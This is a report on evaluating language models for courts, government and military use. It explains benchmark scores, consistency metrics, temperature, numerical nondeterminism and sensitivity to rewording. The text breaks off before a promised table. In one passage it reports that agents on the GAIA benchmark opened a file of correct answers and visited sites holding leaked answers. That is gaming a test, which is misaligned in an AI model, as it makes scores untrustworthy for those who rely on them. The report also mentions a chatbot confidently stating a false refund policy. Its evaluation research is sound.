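# Evaluating language models for law, government and military use: consistency across repeated runs and rewordings

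## Language models in law, government and the military, and what a benchmark measures

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict how a passage continues, then train it further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok are examples. Judges, civil servants and armed forces now use these models to summarise files, search rules and draft documents. Researchers have also tested how they would advise on more serious matters, including the use of nuclear weapons.

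People judging whether a model is good enough for legal, government or military work often start with its benchmark scores, which give the share of test questions it answers correctly. A court or ministry would also want to know whether the model gives the same answer when someone repeats a question exactly (run-to-run consistency) or rewords it (wording consistency). The way a model arrives at an answer helps explain why benchmark scores don't measure this.

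### From a prompt to an answer

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it starts to answer. In an office product, it contains the user's question and usually also the organisation's standing instructions, any documents the software has looked up, and the earlier part of the conversation. Two caseworkers who ask the same thing in different words have therefore submitted different prompts.

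Software first splits the prompt into tokens, short pieces of text that are often whole common words and sometimes fragments of rarer ones. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The software converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token according to them, and adds it to the text. The model computes new scores for the longer text, and the process repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end. Many recent models generate intermediate reasoning this way before the final answer. Because each new set of scores depends on the tokens already drawn, a different word early in a summary can change the rest of it.

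Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters each draw. If a candidate token *i* has the score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all candidates. Suppose a tribunal's software asks whether to admit a late appeal and accepts only "admit" or "refuse", and the model's scores for the two are 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the chance of "admit" is about 73%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises it to 88%, and raising the temperature to 2 brings it down to 62%. At a temperature of 0 the software simply takes the token with the highest score, though in practice hardware and software can still make the result vary.

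A run is one complete answer to one prompt. In the invented tribunal, if somebody asked the model five times at a temperature of 1, all five answers would match only about 20% of the time. Somebody who asked once would see a one-word answer and no sign that the model could also give the other one. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) used a temperature of 1 because it was the default for every model tested when software called the model directly.

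### What a benchmark score records

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an answer key. Testers put each question to the model, usually once and in one fixed wording, and compare the reply with the key. A program can mark multiple-choice answers by matching letters, while a person or a second model marks longer answers. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, so a model that gets 450 out of 500 legal questions right scores 90%. Each of those 450 answers is a single sample of the model's possible replies, so the score doesn't show how many would stay the same on a second run or if the tester had reworded the question.

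Tests of dangerous capability have a different purpose, which is to find out whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers and government institutes run them and use the results to decide on release and safeguards. Testers want to know the most the model can do, so it makes sense to give it tools and repeated attempts, since even one success in twenty may be alarming. A judge who relies on a model for summaries worries instead about the one summary in twenty that goes wrong. Neither kind of test usually measures whether the system behaves the same way each time.

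Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, each with a fixed list of options and no correct answer. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by filling in different states and adding framing sentences. Each of eight models answered every prompt five times, at a temperature of 1 and with the options in a new random order each time, which gave 380,560 responses. In one crisis scenario, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick chose to threaten conventional force in four runs and to use it in the fifth. The researchers reason that a tendency belongs to a model only if it persists through changes that should not matter, such as asking again or reordering the options. A single run per question could not have shown whether a tendency persists, however many questions they had written.

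### Present uses

Most of the uses that courts and governments acknowledge are clerical or preparatory. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, commits the courts to adopting AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026) reports that the pilots behind it covered summarising, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis, and examined the tools' reliability and how much human checking they needed. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes the central prohibition, that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case".

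In the First-tier Tribunal case *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall described his own use of a language model in unusual detail. He had to decide which documents the UK tax authority, HMRC, should disclose in a dispute over about £15 million of tax. He used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, in a private version that the judiciary provides, mainly to summarise the parties' documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with the tool. He said the case suited the tool because he was deciding a case-management question on written submissions and did not have to judge any witness's honesty.

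Immigration tribunals use AI for more of the work of preparing a decision. In *Criminal Proceedings*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sackman (2026) confirmed a pilot of automated transcription to help judges in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber prepare and write decisions. The Justice AI Unit, a team at the Ministry of Justice, reports that the pilot has reduced note-taking and sped up preparation, but gives no figures. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, training materials also encourage judges to have Copilot outline a case, list the disputed issues and insert those issues into decision templates. Judges may not use Copilot for analysis, but they may use it to check a decision against summaries of the evidence and submissions and to point out omissions. In its reply to the newspaper, the courts service (HMCTS) described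 a much narrower tool that transcribes decisions judges dictate.

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of US federal judges. Of the 500 contacted, 112 replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most frequent use for 30% of the users and document review for 15.5%, while Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* gives a figure below 5% for informing or making decisions. These figures are rough because more than three quarters of the sample did not reply and the judges were describing their own habits. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, a co-author of the study, told Wu in *Judges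 are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that he has a tool build timelines from court filings and sometimes asks it for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he may let it draft the ruling after he has decided the case.

Government departments have published less about their own casework. According to The Independent's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* (2026), caseworkers at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, use AI to summarise asylum interview transcripts and to search policy guidance, including guidance on whether a country is safe to return to. These would ordinarily be called research and summarising tasks, and a person still makes the decision. But the interview is often the core of an asylum claim, and the asylum seeker does not learn that AI has summarised it. In the other well-documented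 British case, the Ministry of Justice's transcription pilot, the department supplies the tool and a judge uses the output.

The largest deployment in any of the three domains is probably military. The US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models, in December 2025. It had passed one million unique users by February, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In September a senior official said it had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The portal began with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the August expansion, in which ChatGPT was meant for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI's examples include summarising guidance, drafting contracting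 papers and writing compliance checklists, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026).

Armed forces have also tried models closer to operations. According to accounts that Shrivastava and colleagues collected, by 2024 the US Marine Corps and Army had adopted them to improve battle planning and assist commanders, and the Air Force had launched a system for wargaming. Governments have been firmest about nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use them. Jensen and colleagues accept this but still see a reason to test models, because a model can shape the assessments and options that reach the person deciding.

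Their point also applies to the courts. Official policy nearly everywhere allows AI for drafting and research but reserves decisions for people. Draft rules from India's Supreme Court would prohibit the use of AI to reach decisions, as Bakshi (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*. Transcribing a hearing is clearly different from deciding a case, but the line is harder to draw for tasks in between. A list of disputed issues determines what the judge will consider first, and a summary that omits a detail can change a decision without recommending anything. Court staff can check the output against the original, but that takes time, and people use these tools largely to save time. Judge Rodriguez estimates that a chronology would take his clerks between half an hour and an hour.

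### What makes these uses high-stakes

Courts and agencies owe the same treatment to people in the same position. Suppose two asylum seekers give the same account, including an arrest, but a language model's summary of the second interview leaves the arrest out. A good average score over thousands of summaries does not help the second applicant. Human officials are inconsistent too, and a fair assessment of any tool would measure their consistency as well as the tool's. But a model adds variation that is unrelated to the facts of the case or anyone's view of them.

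Some errors are also permanent. A government cannot reliably undo the return of a refugee to a country that persecutes them, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Appeals do catch mistakes in law and administration, and the parties in the *Evans* case had 56 days to apply for permission to appeal. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, which is difficult for an applicant who does not know that a summary exists.

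Many of the questions have no agreed answer, so Jensen and colleagues left an answer key out of their benchmark. Ordinary legal work has many smaller examples. Judge McNall found merit in both sides' arguments about disclosure and took what he called "a middle course", but another careful judge might have ruled differently. Accuracy is hard even to define for such a decision. Consistency can still be measured by comparing a system's answers with one another, but it is a weaker property than accuracy, because a model that gave the same bad advice every time would be consistent.

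Finally, someone has to answer for the result. Judge McNall wrote "I am the decision-maker", and the judiciary's statement makes the judge fully accountable for any AI output in judicial work. Accountability is easier to promise when everyone knows where AI was used. In 2023 a Mr Elsbury asked HMRC whether it had used AI in rejecting claims for research tax credits, because the rejection letters were so uniform that he had become suspicious. Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* describes how HMRC would neither confirm nor deny it and a tribunal ordered it to answer. The order did not establish that HMRC had used AI. Uniform letters would not have shown that HMRC was treating similar claims alike either, since the same standard paragraph can be sent to people with very different cases.

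## Why a high benchmark score does not show that a system is reliable

A benchmark score adds up successes over many cases, so two systems with the same score can behave very differently on any one case. Suppose a tribunal tests two systems on 100 past cases, each a yes-or-no question with a known answer, such as whether an appeal arrived in time. System A gets the same 90 cases right and the same 10 wrong on every run. System B has a 90% chance of being right on each case, regardless of its earlier answers. Both average 90%, though B could easily score three points higher or lower on a single run.

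The clerk can tell them apart only by running the cases again. Five runs of A always agree. Five runs of B agree on a case only if B is right all five times or wrong all five times, and the probability of that is

0.9^5 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.59

so B gives mixed answers on about 41 cases in 100. The tribunal can also find A's ten failures and look for something they have in common. If they all involve notices sent to an old address, staff can take those cases away from the tool. B's mistakes fall on different cases each time, so staff can't know in advance which ones to check.

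B still has some advantages over A. If A's ten failures all involve applicants from one country, it treats those applicants badly every time until somebody notices. B's mistakes are also easier to reduce. The tribunal could run each case five times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 99% of the time. Voting doesn't help A, because it corrects errors only on cases that a system gets right more often than wrong. Most real systems probably lie somewhere between the two, and a score of 90% doesn't show where.

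### Four parts of reliability

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, they need an agreed definition of failure and an operational profile, which lists the inputs the system will receive in use and how often each occurs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents have neither yet. An agent is a language model running in software that lets it use tools and take several steps, for instance to search the web or change a flight booking. The researchers therefore measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four properties that recur in safety standards for aircraft, reactors, cars and railways. They split these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

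Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when someone repeats a task. The metric that matters most for a court or agency is outcome consistency:

C_out = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. A task that the agent always passes or always fails gets 1, and an even split gets 0. System A therefore scores 1. System B has p = 0.9 on every case and scores 0.8², or 0.64. (Those are the values for very many runs. With only five, a task can get just 1, 0.36 or 0.04, and B would score about 0.71 on average.)

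Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail, and ignores the content of the answers. This makes no difference on a yes-or-no question, but on an open question, an agent that gives five different wrong answers counts as perfectly consistent. Other metrics measure whether the agent takes the same kinds of action in each run, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its time and cost vary.

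An earlier preprint of the paper miscalculated outcome consistency. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their scores, the old formula gave 0 to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. In effect, it measured the share of tasks with five matching outcomes, so B would have scored 0.59. Readers may still come across the old scores of 30% to 75% in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers' post about the preprint. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87, but they cover a different list of models.

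Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. Its three metrics all have the same form:

R = accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1

The change can be a tool fault, a different data format or reworded instructions. Because the formula compares only totals, the score stays at 1 if rewording makes the agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail. A high score under rewording therefore doesn't show that the agent got the same result on each task.

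Predictability is whether the agent's own confidence is a useful warning. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy ruled this out, but the chatbot showed no doubt, and a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay. To test for this, the researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. An agent has good calibration if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. It has good discrimination if it gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. These can come apart: an agent that reports 70% every time, and is right 70% of the time, has perfect calibration but gives no help in choosing which answers to check. The main predictability score, which statisticians call a Brier score, combines the two:

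P = 1 − the average over all tasks of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Safety here has a narrow meaning, which is how often the agent breaks a rule in its task and how much harm that does:

S = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. They leave safety out because an average would hide the failures of a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%. Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits for such failures.

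### What repeated tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. They used only the 165 questions in its validation set. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and issues refunds or changes bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used the remaining 26.

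Each agent attempted every task five times. It also worked from five paraphrases of each instruction, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In another round, the test software made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where a model allowed it, which removes deliberate randomness from the output. They warn that agents may be less reliable in ordinary use, where a higher temperature is common.

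Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability rose only a little. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google illustrates this with scores for older and newer Gemini models. The consistency score in the table combines consistency in outcomes, actions and resource use.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
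| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

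Between the two Pro models, accuracy on GAIA went up by almost 24 points and consistency by 0.04. The two scales aren't comparable, so these figures don't show that consistency lagged far behind. Robustness scores, for example, were already close to their maximum and had little room to rise.

The best outcome consistency in the tracker is 0.87. A task run five times can score only 1 (all runs agree), 0.36 or 0.04, so an average of 0.87 means that the agent both passed and failed between 14% and 20% of the tasks. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has an average accuracy of 71.1% and an outcome consistency of 0.71, which means that 30% to 45% of its tasks had mixed outcomes.

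Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is smaller and cheaper than 2.5 Pro, was less accurate but had slightly higher outcome consistency (0.73 against 0.69). Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, may also have contributed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, don't let users set the temperature, so the researchers left them on default settings. They class 2.5 Pro as a reasoning model and 2.5 Flash as an efficient one, so the two may have run at different temperatures. However, a public agency that bought the larger model would have the same default settings and would get the same variation.

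Agents have become better at estimating how often they are right. Calibration scores in the tracker range from 0.36 to 0.93, and most of the high scores belong to recent models. Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, has improved on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest average accuracy of the 15 agents, 80.0%, but its discrimination score is only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. A caseworker who used its confidence to decide which answers to check would do little better than picking them at random.

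Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered data formats. Their scores for handling rewording varied more, from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewording did little harm on τ-bench but considerably lowered several models' accuracy on GAIA, perhaps because an agent that misreads an open question can spend the whole task searching for the wrong thing. Compliance with the rules clearly improved, and the best recent agents followed them on 98% or 99% of tasks. The most common violation on τ-bench was an incorrect charge or refund.

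### Whether the test measures the job

A system could do well on all of these metrics and still be unfit for a court, because the test tasks may have little to do with the court's work. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Testers can't observe a model's "legal reasoning" directly either, only its answers to particular questions.

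*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Less than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 41% used at least some invented tasks, and about 37% used tasks that stand in for real ones, such as exam-style questions. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so in most of the papers a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

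These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also covers only published research, and a ministry's private tests might be better or worse.

Exam results deserve particular care because people already trust exams. An exam board rarely asks the same question three times in different words, since a candidate who understands it once will normally understand it again. Bean and colleagues point out that this assumption isn't safe for language models, which can change their answers after a minor rewording, and they recommend adding reworded questions to benchmarks. A good bar exam result is evidence of how well a model answers bar exam questions, and it would take separate evidence to show that the result also predicts how well the model builds a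 chronology from 300 pages of correspondence.

Errors in the answer key can also distort a score. On all 50 of τ-bench's airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 52.8% and a predictability score of 0.56. On the 26 tasks with verified answers, its accuracy was 71.8% and its predictability score was 0.78. Some of the difference may come from differences between the two sets of tasks, but an agent that solves a task, reports high confidence and is marked wrong because of a faulty key will look less accurate and more overconfident than it is.

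Agents taking the GAIA benchmark could open a file containing the correct answers, and many had gone to websites where copies of the answers were available. File names also revealed which benchmark the agents were taking. Princeton fixed these problems before producing the current scores. Earlier scores partly measured how well agents could find the answers.

Automated marking can also introduce errors. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) gave small open models extra training on subjects such as school science, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Some models that had trained on multiple-choice questions answered everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous information. Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying text as safe or unsafe, marked many of these meaningless replies as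 unsafe. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the extra training had made the models dangerous, when it had made them incoherent. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge rule violations in their tests and list this as a limitation, so the improvement in compliance is less certain than the changes in accuracy.

### Whether better models will make reliability testing unnecessary

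There is a good argument that these concerns will not matter for long. A system that is always right is also consistent, even when questions are reworded, and it can accurately report complete confidence. If models keep improving, a ministry might do better to buy the most accurate one than to pay for thousands of repeated runs.

Rabanser and colleagues answer this objection in an appendix. They accept it for a perfect system but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. In the meantime, two agents with equal accuracy can differ as much as systems A and B.

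The objection is mathematically stronger than their reply suggests. For a given average accuracy a, outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)², which is the value for a system with the same chance of success on every task. B is therefore the least consistent system possible at 90% accuracy. The minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but outcome consistency clearly depends on it, and so does the main predictability score. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task gets 0.35 if it is right 20% of the time and 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time, although in both cases its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad.

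Accuracy and overall reliability also rise together in the published scores. Their correlation across the 15 agents in the tracker is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, asked whether the twelve metrics overlap with one another, and part of the answer seems to be that several of them overlap with accuracy. Accuracy alone would be enough to rank these agents roughly by overall reliability.

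For outcome consistency, though, the correlation is only about 0.43. The four most accurate agents do have the four highest consistency scores, so better models seem to have brought some improvement at the top. But GPT-5.5 scores 0.71, almost the same as the 0.70 scored by an agent with 27.9% accuracy. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scores 0.80 because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would also miss differences between agents with nearly equal accuracy. Two agents with about 50% accuracy have consistency scores of 0.67 and 0.55, and two with about 79% have scores of 0.87 and 0.81.

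All of these figures come from two benchmarks, and neither contains any legal, administrative or military work. There are only 26 airline tasks, so each one is worth almost four percentage points. Results also depend heavily on the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, and a different set might have changed the results. The scores are reasonable evidence that accuracy and consistency can diverge, but a tribunal can't use them to determine how consistent a given model would be on asylum interviews.

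Evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and found substantial progress in choosing a tool for a single step, in short web tasks and in narrowly defined programming. On WebArena, a test of web navigation, the best reported success rate rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months. They also found that failures multiply as tasks get longer, and that agents that can do each part of a task often can't complete the whole task. Their selection leans towards reports of failure, because they left out papers that reported only an accuracy figure without analysing errors. Many of the results also come from models that developers have since replaced.

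Results on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which models must write travel plans that meet many constraints at once, such as budgets and dates, suggest that reliability doesn't have to come from the model. In 2024, GPT-4 met every requirement in only 0.6% of attempts. Stronger reasoning models raised this to about 10%. The best reported result, about 65%, came from combining reasoning models with separate software that checked the plans. A tribunal could similarly use a few lines of ordinary code to count the days to a filing deadline.

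The objection is stronger for some jobs than for others. If a tool only has to find the date on a letter, a good model may soon be right so often that repeated testing finds almost no errors, and a few thousand runs could confirm this cheaply. A tool can also be less reliable if a person reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. The reviewer still has to be able to spot the assistant's mistakes, and a missing sentence in a summary is hard to notice without reading the original.

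The objection assumes that accuracy can approach 100%, so it is weakest for questions with no agreed answer to measure accuracy against, such as the choices in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear scenarios or Judge McNall's ruling on disclosure. Suppose a model recommends admitting a finely balanced late appeal on one run and refusing it on the next. An experienced judge might accept either recommendation, so a more capable model would have no error to correct, and the applicant's result could still depend on which run the tribunal used.

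## Why the same question can get different answers

A language model can give different answers to an identical question because the software chooses each token partly at random, and because the underlying arithmetic varies slightly between runs. Rewording the question can also change the answer. Engineers can remove nearly all of the variation between identical runs if they accept slower software, but no setting makes a model treat two wordings as the same question.

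### Chance in the choice of tokens

Engineers call the formula that turns scores into probabilities the softmax function. With only two candidate tokens, whose scores are z_1 and z_2, it gives the first a probability of

p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2) / T))

Only the gap between the two scores matters, and lowering the temperature T has the same effect as widening the gap.

Suppose a model is drafting a note for a tribunal about a late appeal. The appellant blames illness but has sent no medical certificate. The note so far reads "The appellant has", and the leading candidates for the next token are "explained", with a score of 2.0, and "not", with a score of 1.6. At a temperature of 1, the gap of 0.4 gives "explained" a chance of about 60%. One run continues "explained that illness caused the delay" and another continues "not sent any medical evidence". Both statements are true, but every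 later score depends on the words already in the note. If the model goes on to recommend admission 90% of the time after the first opening and 20% of the time after the second, it recommends admission in

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

or 62% of all runs. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the chance of "explained" to 69%. A temperature of 0 would produce it every time, and the recommendation would hardly ever change.

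Longer answers have more places where two runs can pick different tokens. If a summary has 20 places where the most likely token has a 95% chance of being picked, a run will include the most likely token at all 20 only about 36% of the time. Most of these differences are harmless, such as "started" instead of "began", so two runs can differ in dozens of words and still reach the same conclusion.

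### Why a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same text

Even at a temperature of 0, which should remove chance, a model's scores shift slightly because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from sums of thousands of numbers, so the order of addition affects their last digits.

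Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute changes in the order in which numbers are added to the way a graphics processor (GPU) schedules many small calculations at once. Horace He disputes this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. He multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result each time. He argues that servers process requests from several users in batches, and that the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The answer a clerk gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although none of their text reaches the clerk.

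Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The company counted texts as different even if they made the same claims, so a reader might have found few substantive disagreements among the 80.

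The company fixed this by rewriting the GPU programs to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. The company says much of the delay came from software it had not yet optimised. Even with the improved version, an agency would need about 60% more computing time for the same work.

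Rounding can change the chosen token only where two candidates are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. They ran four small open models at a temperature of 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. On a set of 500 problems, its accuracy varied by only about 1 point, so much of the larger variation came from the small size of the first test. Calculating with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits than the usual 16-bit ones, removed almost all the variation.

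Getting identical output also depends on using the same type of hardware. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the Thinking Machines programs make results repeatable only when the GPU design stays the same, and newer software aims to match results across designs. This could matter to an appeal court that wants to reproduce a summary a year later, after the supplier has changed its machines.

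### Changes that the user does not control

Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five recent models on 100 moral scenarios, three times each, with reasoning mode on and off. Anthropic's interface did not allow a temperature of 0 in reasoning mode, and OpenAI's used a default above 0. The yes-or-no verdict varied across the three identical runs on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. That rate is low, but three runs can miss a lot of inconsistency. A model that gives one verdict 90% of the time will give three matching verdicts in 73% of such tests.

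Switching on reasoning changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between sets of three runs. But they suggest that a supplier could alter some answers by changing the default reasoning setting, without changing the model.

A supplier can also replace the model behind a product name or rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt. There is little evidence on how often suppliers do this without telling anyone. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) left OpenAI's models out of the main tests in *State of What Art?* partly because closed services reportedly added undisclosed instructions to users' prompts or sent those prompts to other models. They relied on a 2023 report and did not measure the practice themselves.

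An agency can't tell from one changed answer that a model has been updated, because the old model might have given that answer too. The agency would need stored results from repeated runs. If a test question produced "admit" in 20 of 20 runs in March and 12 of 20 in June, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Some suppliers offer dated versions of a model that stay fixed, which removes this cause of variation until they withdraw the version.

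### Rewording the question

Rewording a question, unlike chance or rounding, gives the model a different prompt, so the scores can change from the first token of the answer.

Early studies found that rewording instructions could greatly change a model's performance. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 175 versions of the instructions for a typical task. When they changed "excludes" to "lacks", the average performance of Flan-T5-large, a small Google model, fell by 28%, while that of a larger model in the same family rose by 46%. On another task, one model ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another that meant the same thing. Nearly all of these models are now obsolete, and many were very small by current standards.

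Some of the variation reported in early studies also came from how answers were scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 instruction templates each. Under conventional automatic scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When a second language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The models had often given the right answer in a form that the conventional scoring didn't recognise.

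Hua and colleagues conclude that models are more robust to rewording than researchers had believed. Their evidence is strong for average scores, but their human check is less reassuring about individual questions. People marked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and the answers were all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions. The share was 52% for graduate-level science questions.

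In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then gave all six versions to 34 models. They kept the answer options in the same order and always took the most likely token. On average, the models gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The best models of the time were clearly more consistent than this average. Several of the lowest-ranked models had almost identical scores of about 24%, which suggests that they picked the same option whatever the question. Such models would look perfectly consistent, so the average mixes very different kinds of behaviour. All 34 models date from 2024 or earlier.

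The most careful of these studies is Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They used open questions instead of multiple choice and discarded any paraphrase that automatic checks found to differ in meaning. When people reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions, they agreed with the checks in 92% to 98% of cases. The researchers used deterministic settings, so deliberate randomness could not explain the differences. For each question they recorded whether the 13 models' replies were correct or incorrect, with a third category on factual questions for declining to answer. These are the results for GPT-4.1, the most accurate of the 13 on factual questions:

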